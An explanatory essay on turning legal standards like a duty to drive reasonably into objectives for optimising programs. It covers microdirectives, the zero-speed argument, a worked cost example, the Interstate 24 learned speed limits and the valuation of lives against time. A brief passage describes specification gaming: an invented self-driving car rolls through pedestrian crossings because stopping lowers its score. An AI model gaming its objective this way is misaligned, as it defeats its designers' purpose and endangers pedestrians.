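# Turning a legal standard into a machine's objective: the case of minimising traffic accidents

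## What does it mean to give a machine a legal standard as its objective?

Much of the law sets people a goal and leaves them to work out how to meet it. For example, motorists have a duty to drive reasonably, but that duty doesn't specify speeds, following distances or weather conditions. People can follow such a law because drivers decide what is reasonable as they drive, and judges decide again if a case comes to court. But an optimising computer program searches for the action that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible, so someone has to specify that quantity before the program starts.

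Two law professors, Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago and Anthony Niblett of the University of Toronto, have worked out in a series of articles since 2015 what legislatures would have to do to give a machine a legal standard as its objective. Niblett also co-founded a company that brings machine learning to legal work, an interest he discloses. Casey and Niblett's 2019 paper, *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, uses the speed limit as its example because data on driving are plentiful. The example is also convenient because traffic law already regulates the same behaviour both with exact numbers and with phrases like "drive reasonably".

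### Rules and standards

Legal scholars divide laws by form into rules and standards. A rule is a law whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit. Once a court knows that a car was going faster, the legal result follows. A standard is a law whose content a judge or other official settles when applying it to the facts. Under a duty to drive reasonably, for example, driving at 50 miles per hour may be lawful on a dry afternoon and unlawful on the same road in fog.

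Rules and standards go wrong in different ways. A rule is overinclusive when it restricts conduct outside its purpose, as when a limit of 55 miles per hour holds back a careful driver on an empty road in good light. It is underinclusive when it misses conduct within its purpose, as when the same limit permits driving at 54 in fog. A standard can fit both cases because the judge knows what the conditions were, but the driver has to guess beforehand what the judge will think. In the 1990s, Montana replaced its numerical limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. According to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, much litigation followed, and the Montana Supreme Court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of what they had to do.

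Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, treated the choice between rules and standards as a matter of cost in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In his account, somebody has to work out the content of a law either way, and the two forms differ in when that happens and who bears the cost. With a rule, the legislature does the work once, in advance. With a standard, drivers pay for advice or guess each time they act, and courts bear the cost again each time they decide a case. Which form is cheaper therefore depends mostly on how often the situation comes up. Let F be the extra cost of working out a rule beforehand, c the extra cost per occasion of leaving the content open, and n the number of occasions. The rule is cheaper when n × c is greater than F. In an invented example, if a study of a road costs 100,000 dollars and each disputed case costs 500 dollars more to argue and decide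 under a standard, the rule is cheaper once there are more than 200 cases.

Speeding is common and varies little from case to case, so it is worth setting a speed limit in advance. A crash that involves black ice, a fallen load and a child on a bicycle may happen once in a decade, so a legislature that wrote a rule for it would probably waste the effort. Under the law of negligence, courts decide after such a crash whether the people involved acted as a reasonable person would have in the same situation.

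Kaplow distinguished when a law is given its content from how detailed that content is. A rule can in principle be as detailed as any judgment, with one limit for rain, another for dusk and a third for lorries with worn tyres. Legislatures rarely write such rules because drafting them takes too much work and no driver could remember them all. If a machine drafted the rules and showed each driver only the one that applied, both obstacles would shrink. Scholars do not all accept timing as the dividing line between rules and standards, and Casey and Niblett report wide disagreement about what the two words even mean. Timing is nevertheless the right distinction for a study of programs, because their designers must decide what counts as reasonable before any crash happens.

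### The microdirective

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2015), Casey and Niblett gave the name "microdirectives" to the laws that such machines would make possible. These are specific commands that an algorithm derives from a general legal objective and sends to the people they bind. To regulate speed, for example, the legislature would enact only an objective, such as minimising injuries for a stated amount of delay, which would look like a standard on the statute book. An algorithm would then use data on the road, the weather, the traffic and perhaps the driver to predict what would happen on that stretch at 40, 50 or 60 miles per hour. It would pick the speed that best served the objective, and the dashboard would display a command to drive at, say, 48. This command would be as definite as any rule. If it began to rain, the speed might drop to 41 without any action by a legislature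 or court.

Casey and Niblett imagined the whole law as a catalogue of simple commands, one for every possible situation. Two years later, in *Self-Driving Contracts* (2017), they applied the idea to private agreements and compared it to a stack of sealed envelopes, each marked with the circumstances in which to open it. The advantage is that the program's answer is fixed in advance, whereas a judge who fills a gap after the event knows who got hurt and may let that influence the decision. Fixing the answers in advance also makes a badly stated objective dangerous, because the answers will contain the same mistake and nobody reads them all beforehand.

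This requires three technologies: prediction to fill the catalogue, communication to deliver the right entry in time, and monitoring to establish what the conditions were and whether the person complied. Casey and Niblett saw an early form in car insurance. Insurers including Allstate and Progressive offered devices that recorded driving data such as speed, distance, time of day and braking, and adjusted the price of the policy accordingly. Unlike a dashboard command, such a device changes a later bill and leaves the driver to work out what to do differently. Casey and Niblett also expected public law to change more slowly than contracts because people distrust constant government monitoring.

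Road junctions show the same development. Casey and Niblett treat the yield sign as a standard, because drivers must judge whether the traffic requires them to give way. The stop sign is a clunky rule that makes every driver halt, even when no one else is there. A traffic light gives a definite command that changes, and a smart traffic light bases that command on data about the vehicles actually present. Each step shifts decisions from the driver to the people who install the device. They can install a yield sign without deciding what a junction is for, but the engineer who programs a smart light must choose whether it should reduce the total waiting time of all cars, the longest wait of any one car, or the wait of pedestrians.

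### Clarity and forethought

The 2019 essay focuses on that burden. A legislature that sets a limit of 55 miles per hour can leave its purpose unstated. Its members can vote for the limit without agreeing on whether it should prevent accidents, keep traffic flowing or reduce pollution. Casey and Niblett add that lawmakers may have no goal at all. When lawmakers instead tell people to "drive reasonably", they leave the question of purpose to drivers and judges.

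An algorithm needs a precisely stated objective because the relevance of a fact depends on what the law is trying to achieve. A driver's age, for example, helps predict the risk of a crash but is of little use in predicting exhaust fumes. Without an objective, the program cannot tell a useful fact from a useless one, or a correct limit from a mistaken one. Casey and Niblett therefore say that lawmakers must state the objective clearly enough for programmers to turn it into code, and must think ahead, since the objective is fixed once the program starts to run. Lawmakers must also state every competing good and how much of one to give up for another, because an algorithm told only to minimise accidents would set the speed limit at zero.

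Casey and Niblett count some of this as a gain, because value judgments hidden by a bare number would have to be stated openly. They also call it the most likely obstacle to the project. They expect ordinary lawmaking to survive where people disagree about a law's purpose. Their example is criminal sentencing, in which retribution and deterrence depend on different facts and produce different sentences. They argue that bail decisions suit an algorithm better because the objective can be put in measurable terms, weighing flight and new crimes against the burden of detention. Traffic seems to fall between sentencing and bail. Almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad and can be counted, but there is no agreed figure for how many minutes of other people's time preventing one is worth.

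A more basic disagreement is over whether vagueness in law is a defect. If lawmakers use open wording only because detailed rules are too hard to write, detailed rules should replace it once they become easier to write. But if lawmakers use it to leave decisions to people who will see the case, replacing it removes something they wanted. Casey and Niblett concede that lawmakers who value the power to delegate purposes to judges would not choose an algorithm. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Frank Pasquale urged lawmakers and regulators to be cautious about coding legal obligations into software at all. He argued that code and human language both communicate but offer different things, and that in many respects a text cannot have both. One proposed way round the problem is to have a program learn the objective from past judgments or human behaviour, though someone must still decide whose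 judgments and behaviour it should learn from.

### What an objective is made of

On 8 March 2024, a learning algorithm began setting speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*. Each of the 67 controllers chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour and can change it every 30 seconds. A controller receives traffic speed and density from two nearby sensors, and the limit that the next sign down the road is about to show.

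The algorithm learned in a traffic simulator by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a high score. The formula for the score is the reward function, and here it has three terms:

r = w<sub>a</sub>·r<sub>a</sub> + w<sub>s</sub>·r<sub>s</sub> + w<sub>m</sub>·r<sub>m</sub>

The first term, adaptability, lowers the score when a sign over congested traffic shows a high limit. The second, safety, favours limits that step down smoothly as drivers approach the back of a queue. The third, mobility, favours high limits when conditions allow them.

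An objective is the quantity that designers build a program to make as large or as small as possible. On Interstate 24 it is the total of r over time, with nearer rewards counting for more than distant ones. The three numbers marked w are weights. They set the rate at which one good is traded for another, so a larger w<sub>m</sub> would tend to keep 70 on the signs for longer as the road fills up. The weights express the value judgment that Casey and Niblett assign to the lawmaker, and in Tennessee they are part of an engineering design.

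A constraint is a rule that the program may not break, even if breaking it would improve the objective. The American manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 miles per hour from one such sign to the next where traffic is slowing. If the next sign ahead shows 50, this one may show 60 but not 70. The safety term already pushed the algorithm towards gentle steps, but Zhang and colleagues recognised that violations could still occur, because a weight only penalises a bad choice without ruling it out. They therefore added a filter that removes the forbidden speed limits before the algorithm chooses. Further safety guards can override the choice afterwards, but up to 98 percent of the time they left it unchanged.

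The safety term measures how smoothly traffic slows down, and none of the three terms counts crashes. Smoothness is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what they care about. It is a sensible proxy because a driver who has already slowed is less likely to hit the back of a queue, and because a controller can read traffic speed immediately, whereas crashes are rare. Zhang and colleagues report that the crash rate on the corridor fell by 26 percent and the rate of secondary crashes, those that follow from an earlier one, fell by 50 percent. They call the data preliminary, and comparing one year with another cannot by itself separate the effect of the signs from that of other changes on the road.

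### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Computer scientists have terms for the gap between what people want from a program and what they get. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this gap using three levels. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind used the same division and, according to Analytics India Magazine, described the levels as wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

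In an invented example, a designer wants a car that crosses town promptly and neither hurts nor endangers anyone. This is the ideal specification. The designer writes "minimise journey time, with a penalty for every hard stop", which is the design specification. The car then rolls through pedestrian crossings at a steady pace, because stopping lowers its score. The objective inferred from this behaviour is the revealed specification. The program has followed the formula exactly. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

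The division applies to statutes as well as software. A legislature has a purpose, it enacts a text, and people then act under that text. When the law sets a standard, the text contains almost no detail. A judge who asks whether someone drove reasonably works almost directly from the purpose, and can refuse to call the rolling car reasonable even though the statute doesn't mention it. A program has only its written objective to follow, so turning a legal standard into a machine's objective means writing down the detail that the standard was designed to leave out.

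Rudner and Toner warn policymakers to worry about subtle errors that emerge slowly, perhaps only after long use or at large scale. They note that cruder errors, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug in its simulator, usually become obvious before anyone puts the system to use. For example, testers would catch a car that rolls through crossings within a week, but a car that leaves slightly too little room for cyclists might drive for years before anybody saw the pattern in the injury figures.

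### Who receives the objective

"Reduce traffic accidents" can go to three quite different recipients, and the same words have different consequences for each.

A public algorithm that sets speed limits for human drivers, like the one on Interstate 24, controls only the number on a sign, and people decide everything else. Zhang and colleagues expected few drivers to obey, so they trained the algorithm assuming 5 percent compliance, though each car that complies also slows the cars behind it. Human judgment limits the harm from the system's errors, because a driver who sees ice will slow down below the posted limit, but it also reduces the benefit of the system's good decisions.

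Driving software controls a vehicle's steering and brakes. It must make every decision that a duty to drive reasonably covers, such as how far to stay behind a lorry and when to give way. In a car without a human driver, nobody can disregard a foolish command. The manufacturer's engineers normally write the software's design specification. Casey and Niblett expected the balance between speed, accidents, fuel and pollution to matter greatly in regulating this software.

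When a regulator, an insurer or the public judges a company by a safety figure, such as crashes per million miles, and a licence or money depends on it, the figure becomes an objective for the company's managers. They can improve it in ways that neither kind of software can. They can choose the towns and the weather in which the cars run, and they have some say in which events count as crashes in the records. Rudner and Toner describe a similar problem in an ordinary office. Leadership wants employees to understand a subject and requires them to attend one training session a year, but the employees sit through the session and mostly ignore it.

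Under a single law, a regulator may set a figure for a company, the company's engineers may turn that figure into weights in the driving software, and the software may obey a limit posted by a public algorithm. An error in the regulator's figure would then carry over into the weights, and the engineers who entered them might have no reason to suspect it.

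## Why is "minimise accidents" not enough, and what must be weighed against it?

Casey and Niblett remark in one sentence that a program whose only objective is to minimise accidents would set the speed limit at zero. They cite Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), an early attempt by an economist and a law professor to explain in terms of cost how precise laws should be. Setting the remark out as an argument shows which parts of the problem a legislature could change.

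### The zero-speed argument

The argument has three premises. The harm from accidents rises with speed and is zero when nothing moves. The objective counts only accidents. The program selects the speed that best meets the objective, and it can select zero.

A car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 100 km/h carries four times as much energy into a collision as the same car at 50 km/h, and it needs more road to stop. At ordinary speeds, though, slower or reduced traffic is not always safer. One slow car on a fast motorway can cause a crash. In 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, Americans drove 11 percent fewer miles than the year before, yet road deaths rose by seven percent, from 36,355 to 39,007, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). But the argument relies only on the fact that no vehicle hits anything if every vehicle stands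 still.

Only accidents count under "minimise accidents", because the legislature wrote the objective that way. Nobody who votes for fewer accidents wants to end travel, so nobody thinks to mention it. But a day without any travel would get a perfect score under this objective, even though no one could reach work or hospital.

An official with orders to cut accidents would probably lower the speed limit a little, hear the complaints and stop. An optimising program compares all the limits it may set. There are fewer accidents at 30 km/h than at 50, and fewer at 10 than at 30, so the program would choose a limit of zero. Casey and Niblett warn more generally that an imprecise objective can lead to perverse outcomes, and refer readers to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of highly capable AI.

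The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting a premise. A legislature can't change the physics, but it can forbid some of the limits, give the objective to a less literal interpreter, or count other goods besides safety. The last option requires putting weights on those goods, which legislators have good political reasons to avoid, so it is worth checking whether either of the other two would be enough.

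### Can a legislature avoid the weighing?

Suppose the law capped road deaths at 36,640 a year, the number TRIP gives for the United States in 2025. If the program still had to minimise accidents, the cap would change nothing, because a speed limit of zero would satisfy both requirements. A cap matters only when the program has some other aim, such as short journeys. The program would then raise speeds until deaths reached the cap, because with any fewer deaths, some journeys could have been quicker. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, reports that deaths fell 2.5 percent in the first half of 2026. A program working under the cap would have responded to that fall by raising speeds. It would allow the last hundred deaths under the cap to save a few seconds per journey, but not one death above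 it, however much time that saved. Somebody also has to choose the cap, and can hardly do so sensibly without asking how much delay a lower one would cause.

A legislature could instead keep the objective and require that every trip be made. That rules out a limit of zero, but the program would then choose the slowest speed that still gets people there. If a 100 km journey only has to end within 24 hours, a little over 4 km/h is enough, which is walking pace. Tightening the deadline to two hours would raise the limit to 50 km/h. But a deadline is a crude measure of what time is worth, because it treats arriving late as infinitely bad and gives no value to arriving earlier. Someone would also have to set a deadline for each kind of trip.

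A program has only the written objective to go by, whereas sensible people would not take the words so literally. Courts read statutes in the light of their purpose, and a police officer who saw a limit of zero on a motorway would report a broken sign. (Whether a machine could also read a law for its purpose, instead of maximising a number, is a separate proposal.) Good sense rules out limits of zero and 300 km/h, but nobody can derive a choice between 90 and 110 from the words "minimise accidents". Sensible drivers may disagree about that choice, and the program still needs one answer.

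### A worked example

Once time has a weight, the zero disappears. The amounts of money below are invented for illustration, while the shape of the accident curve comes from research on speed and crashes. Let v be the speed in kilometres per hour. A kilometre takes 1/v hours, so if an hour is worth w dollars, the time spent on each kilometre costs w/v. Let accidents cost c·v<sup>4</sup> dollars per kilometre, where c says how dangerous the road is and how heavily the law counts the harm. Then

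cost per km = c·v<sup>4</sup> + w/v

Take w as 20 dollars an hour, and suppose that accidents cost 5 cents per kilometre at 100 km/h, which makes c equal to 0.05/100<sup>4</sup>, or 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Driving slightly faster raises the accident cost at a rate of 4c·v<sup>3</sup> and lowers the time cost at a rate of w/v<sup>2</sup>. At the best speed the two rates are equal, because otherwise a small change in one direction would still save money. Setting 4c·v<sup>3</sup> = w/v<sup>2</sup> and solving for v gives

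v = (w/4c)<sup>1/5</sup>

With these numbers, w/4c is 10<sup>10</sup> and its fifth root is 100, so the best speed is 100 km/h.

| Speed (km/h) | Accident cost ($ per km) | Time cost ($ per km) | Total ($ per km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| 90 | 0.033 | 0.222 | 0.255 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 110 | 0.073 | 0.182 | 0.255 |
| 130 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.297 |

Because of the fifth root, the best speed changes much less than the weights do. If the accident cost doubles, the best speed falls only to about 87 km/h, and if it rises tenfold, to about 63. Cutting the value of an hour from 20 dollars to one dollar gives about 55 km/h, and even one cent an hour gives about 22. A legislature that gets its weights wrong by a factor of two will therefore post a limit that people can argue about. The best speed drops to zero, stopping all traffic, only when w is exactly zero,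 as it is when the legislature forgets to count time. Only the ratio of w to c matters, so if inflation doubles both, the limit stays the same.

Accident costs are more than twice as high at 110 as at 90, but the total cost is almost the same, about 25.5 cents per kilometre. An economist might therefore call the choice between the two limits unimportant. That would treat a small time saving for every driver as nearly cancelling much greater harm to a few people.

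The same formula gives the value of time implied by a cap on accident costs. Suppose a legislature sets no value on time and orders that accident costs stay below 2.5 cents per kilometre, with speeds as high as that permits. The resulting limit is 84 km/h. A program with an explicit weight would choose the same limit if an hour were worth about 8.40 dollars, so the legislature has in effect valued time at that rate. On a road with a different c, the same cap would imply a different value.

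### How steeply does harm rise with speed?

The fourth power comes from Göran Nilsson, a traffic researcher who compared crashes on Swedish roads before and after speed limits changed. In his "power model", the number of injury crashes changes with the square of the average speed, and the number of fatal crashes with its fourth power. A five percent rise in average speed would mean roughly 10 percent more injury crashes and 22 percent more fatal ones.

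Rune Elvik of the Institute of Transport Economics in Oslo tested the model in 2009 against more than a hundred studies from many countries. The fourth power fitted fatal crashes on rural roads and motorways well. In towns the exponent was around 2.6, and for injury crashes of all kinds it was about 1.5. Elvik later argued that an exponential curve fits better than a power, which would mean the effect of a five percent change in speed depends on the initial speed.

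These differences affect the best speed limit. If the accident cost stays at 5 cents per kilometre at 100 km/h and only the exponent changes, an exponent of 3.5 moves the best speed to 103 km/h, which hardly matters. An exponent of 2 moves it to 126 km/h, because slowing down then reduces harm by less. The example's curve is therefore reasonable for deaths on open roads but too steep for minor injuries, and a program that used one curve for both would set the wrong limit for at least one of them. The research covers ordinary traffic speeds, so it doesn't support using the curve at walking pace. The zero-speed argument doesn't depend on the curve's exact shape at those speeds, because it requires only that harm be zero at zero speed and rise from there.

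### Where do the weights come from?

Courts have long weighed safety against the burden of achieving it, mostly without numbers. The best-known American statement of this approach comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if he fails to take precautions when B is less than P × L.

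In the example above, slowing from 110 to 100 km/h costs a driver 1.8 cents of time per kilometre and saves 2.3 cents of expected accident costs, so a driver who stays at 110 is negligent under Hand's test. Slowing from 100 to 90 costs 2.2 cents and saves 1.7, so the test doesn't require it. Repeating the test with smaller and smaller steps would settle on 100 km/h. On this reading, the duty to drive reasonably already contains an objective. Harris (1992), in *A Public Choice Analysis*, credits Richard Posner with that conclusion. Posner argued that negligence law serves to bring about the level of accidents and safety that the costs justify. Harris considers this a testable hypothesis but does not accept all of Posner's analysis.

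Hand himself was more doubtful, writing two years after the barge case that his factors mostly cannot be measured. A jury can still reach a verdict, because it only has to decide whether a particular driver was careful enough on one occasion, without putting a figure on how much care would have been enough. A program has to calculate that figure, so it needs values for B, P and L that no court has had to supply.

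Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, moved the question from the single case to the whole system in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He held that accident law should reduce the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. The formula in the example is a sum of this kind, with lost time as the cost of avoidance. Minimising accidents alone reduces the first cost but puts no limit on the second. Calabresi also held that a system of accident law had to be just, and that a cheaper arrangement could be rejected because it was unjust.

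The law has to intervene because drivers left to themselves would count only the costs that fall on them. Lecture notes from MIT make the same point about a manufacturer whose product will harm the buyer with probability p and damage d. Any repair that costs less than p × d is efficient, but whether the manufacturer makes it depends on who pays for the damage. If the driver in the example bears only half of the accident cost and other people bear the rest, he will prefer to drive at about 115 km/h. A limit of 100 km/h, or a court that makes him pay for the whole harm, would bring his speed down to 100.

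Weighing lives against time requires a price for a small change in the risk of death. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay 142 dollars to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay 14.2 million dollars for a measure that would save, on average, one of them. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for slightly more safety, not what they would pay to save a named person or accept in exchange for their own death.

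The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current official value of a statistical life, 14.2 million dollars, in a March 2026 update for studies that use 2025 as their base year. The figure was 9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes. The department also sets a value for time. Its first guidance on the subject, in 1997, set the value of an hour as a percentage of hourly income, which varied with the purpose, mode and distance of the trip. For personal travel, the rate is now 21.80 dollars an hour for local trips and 28.20 dollars for trips between cities.

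Federal economists already add the value of lives saved to the value of time saved. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of U.S. Department of Transportation slides for applicants for road and rail funding, describes a hypothetical project that replaces a level crossing where seven people died in ten years. At $13.7 million per death (the 2024 figure), the deaths avoided are worth $9.59 million a year. The crossing also delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, with an average of 1.52 people per car, and the time saved is worth $403,155 a year. Dividing the value of a life by the value of an hour shows that the department values one life the same as about 628,000 hours, or roughly 72 years, of time saved in traffic.

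Official figures change the example less than one might expect. TRIP puts the American death rate in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At 14.2 million dollars a life, deaths cost about 15.6 cents per mile, or 9.7 cents per kilometre, nearly double the 5 cents assumed above. But with 1.52 people per car, travel time is worth about 33 dollars per car per hour, also more than the example assumed. If the death rate applied to a road at 100 km/h, the best speed would be about 97 km/h. This is only a check on the size of the invented numbers, because the national rate mixes motorways with city streets and the calculation leaves out injuries.

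Governments' decisions can imply different weights from the official ones. After 1987, many American states raised the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In a study cited in the MIT notes, the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone estimated that drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. States that accepted this trade behaved as if a life were worth at most 125,000 hours, about a fifth of today's official rate. A program that learned its weights from past speed limits would reach quite different answers from one that took them from the department's tables, and neither source is obviously the right one.

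Official weights also change with the government. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Transportation withdrew its value for carbon dioxide emissions. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a value of 48 dollars a ton in the state's own model and a federal value of zero. Cars at motorway speeds burn more fuel the faster they go, so a program using California's value would set a slightly lower limit than one using the federal value for the same road.

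The value assigned to a life has also changed. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, began to count a child's life as worth twice an adult's, reasoning that people pay more to protect children. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) records that the economist Kip Viscusi saw no sound reason for the approach. Legal Newsline's *Federal agency strikes Biden-era value of children's lives* reports that the commission has now returned to one value for all ages. Lisa Robinson, a Harvard researcher whose work the commission had used, had objected that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday. A traffic program could use either weighting. Doubling the value of children's lives would lead it to slow cars more near schools than near retirement homes, a difference that equal values would remove.

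### Who decides when the law is silent?

If the legislature sets no weights, the software will still contain some. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes one such choice in an autonomous vehicle, where engineers must weigh the accuracy of the software's computations against their speed and decide how much accuracy is enough. For example, one camera may have detected a pedestrian who is not yet in another camera's view, and the car keeps moving while its computers reconcile the two. If the software waits for certainty, it may act too late, but if it acts at once, it may brake for nothing or miss someone.

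Cooper and Levy explain the difficulty with an analogy from a classic computer science paper. Several photographers try to capture a sky full of migrating birds, too wide for one picture. They can't take their pictures at the same instant, and the birds keep moving. They can join the pictures carefully so that each bird appears once, but by then the flock has moved on, and if they hurry, some birds appear twice or not at all.

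This choice interacts with the speed of the car. At 100 km/h a car covers about 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, and at 50 km/h half that. A slower car therefore has more time to compute over the same distance, and a stationary car has no such limit. A moving car must act with less certainty than longer computation could give it. How much less depends on how much the engineer values an hour of the passenger's time and how bad she considers a false alarm, and a statute may mention neither.

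American law leaves most of this to the manufacturer. According to Cooper and Levy, NHTSA relies on car makers to certify their own vehicles before sale, and must gather data and order a recall if a problem emerges. They doubt that this is an adequate check, noting that General Motors concealed a faulty ignition switch for ten years while at least 124 people died. They want tools that would show regulators how a manufacturer has balanced accuracy against speed. Regulators could then write safety standards in advance and, after a crash, find out whether that balance or an ordinary software bug was to blame. Cooper and Levy compare the task to public health, where officials already make similar trade-offs.

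Their evidence shows that engineers choose how to weigh safety against other goals. It does not show that they choose badly, since a company has its own reasons to avoid crashes. But a company may choose a different balance than a legislature would. A robotaxi operator loses fares when its cars are slow, and the pedestrians who would be safer around slower cars are not its customers.

### Objections to the weighing itself

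Not everyone accepts that time should be weighed against lives. Scholars have no agreed standard for judging laws of this kind, according to an Oxford Law Blogs post (2026). The post contrasts Kant, who judged an action by whether its guiding principle could hold as a law for everyone, with Bentham, who judged it by its consequences. In *The Limits and Promise of Instrumental Legal Analysis*, a review of Viscusi's book *Pricing Lives*, Eisler asks whether law should serve outside goals at all or has a moral weight of its own. In road safety, refusing to trade lives for time has become government policy.

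Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997. Its long-term goal is that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic, and its advocates deny that saving enough time could justify a death. Claes Tingvall, who helped to design the policy, and Narelle Haworth argued in 1999 that, under the policy, a road's speed limit should depend on how much force the human body can survive in the kinds of collision possible on that road. They put the highest acceptable speed at 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 where cars can hit each other from the side, 70 where they can meet head-on, and 100 or more where the design of the road rules out all of these.

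Vision Zero permits motorway driving for two reasons. First, it aims to prevent only deaths and serious injuries, and tolerates accidents that cause dented cars or broken wrists. Second, it changes roads as well as speeds. Swedish engineers have fitted cable barriers along the middle of many rural roads, which prevents head-on crashes and allows traffic to go at 100 km/h where 70 would otherwise be the safe speed. A program that controls only a speed limit can't build barriers, so if it had to guarantee that no one ever died, it would have to set the limit at or near zero.

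Barriers cost money, so safety must again be weighed against other things. Sweden cannot rebuild every road at once, and officials must decide where the next krona will prevent the most harm. Meanwhile, many Swedish rural roads without a barrier have limits of 80 km/h, above the 70 that Tingvall and Haworth gave. Annual deaths have fallen from 541 in 1997 to between 200 and 230 in the early 2020s, which is a large improvement but still some way from the goal. In the example, a program would lower the limit from 100 to 70 if the accident cost were six times as high. Vision Zero can be read as a demand for a very heavy weight on life, but its supporters would object that they treat each death as a fault in the road system to put right, whereas minimising the sum means accepting a certain number of deaths in exchange for the time saved. An objective can express their view by giving safety strict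 priority over travel time, but this creates other difficulties.

In *Why Personalized Law?* (2022), Horst Eidenmueller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, objects to the sum on different grounds. He was replying to the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat, who propose that the law set different speed limits, standards of care and even voting rights for different people. They present this as a precision tool that would help lawmakers reach whatever goal they have. Eidenmueller thinks they avoid the real question of what the goal should be. In his view, the goal that fits such laws best is the greatest total welfare, because personalised law and utilitarianism both start from the individual and build up from there. He considers utilitarianism a highly problematic philosophy for a state to act on. He expects the project to end in a "totalitarian dystopia" if a government uses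 its power and modern technology to carry it through without compromise.

The speed example gives some support to his worry. If a personalised program based the value of each driver's time on their income, a driver whose hour is worth 40 dollars would get a limit of about 115 km/h on a road where a driver whose hour is worth 20 dollars gets 100. The richer driver would save time worth more money, while a pedestrian beside the road would face more danger from that car. Total welfare measured in money would still rise, so a program that maximises it would set the higher limit. Planners avoid this by using one average value for everybody, which is a decision about fairness that the arithmetic does not require.

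Eidenmueller's dystopia, though, describes the whole programme taken to its limit, so it is a weaker objection to one speed limit for all the cars on a road. He allows personalised law some limited uses, and he would rather have the state control what he calls "wild personalization" by powerful private actors. Carmakers are such actors, and their software balances time against risk whatever philosophers think of welfare. A government that wanted to control that software would need a view on the right balance.

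Gregory Klass, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that lawmakers could have such a view in advance. In *Tailoring ex Machina*, Klass (2022) argues that they revise their goals, and sometimes abandon them, while working out how to reach them. A legislature might sincerely vote for a high weight on accidents, see that it means 63 km/h on the motorway, and realise that it had never wanted that. Klass regards such revision as how successful lawmaking normally works, and he argues that algorithmic lawmaking has no room for it. The legislature could do some of the revising before the vote by running the program on a few hundred real roads and looking at the speed limits it produced.

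## What counts as an accident, and whose accidents are counted?

The worked example gave accidents a single cost per kilometre, but researchers who count crashes don't agree on what an accident is. Two studies published in 2017 reached very different results for the self-driving cars then on test in the United States. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò and colleagues (2017) calculated that the cars drove an average of 42,017 miles between crashes, against about 500,000 for conventional cars. Eric Teoh and David Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found that the cars in Google's project crashed 64 percent less often per mile than human drivers did. The two teams studied different sets of cars, but much of the contradiction comes from how they defined a crash. Favarò and colleagues used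 California's accident reports, which were required for any damage, however slight, whereas Teoh and Kidd looked for crashes that met the threshold for a police report.

An event outside the legislature's definition costs a program nothing, so a program that minimises accidents has no reason to avoid it.

### Which events count, and how much?

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a federal order, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so a scratched bumper counts. To compare such reports with police records of human crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about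 each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent.

"A reasonable person" is itself a legal standard, so even the count depended on the kind of judgment that someone would have to spell out for a program. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) did this by writing instructions for a large language model that sorted the crash reports. For crashes chosen to match the IIHS sample, the model answered yes or maybe 26.8 percent of the time. When Jang altered details that the instructions said to ignore, such as the operator's name, the model's answer changed about 18 percent of the time.

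A dollar threshold is easier to code but also easier to exploit. If only crashes with more than $1,000 of damage count, a program can have any number of $900 crashes and keep a perfect score.

A bare count also gives a scrape and a death the same weight. If one fleet has 100 scrapes and no deaths, and another has 20 scrapes and one death, the count makes the second fleet look almost five times as safe. At $5,000 per scrape and the official $14.2 million per death, the second fleet's crashes cost $14.3 million and the first fleet's cost $500,000. Safety researchers usually avoid such prices by publishing a separate rate for each level of harm, but a program would still need the prices.

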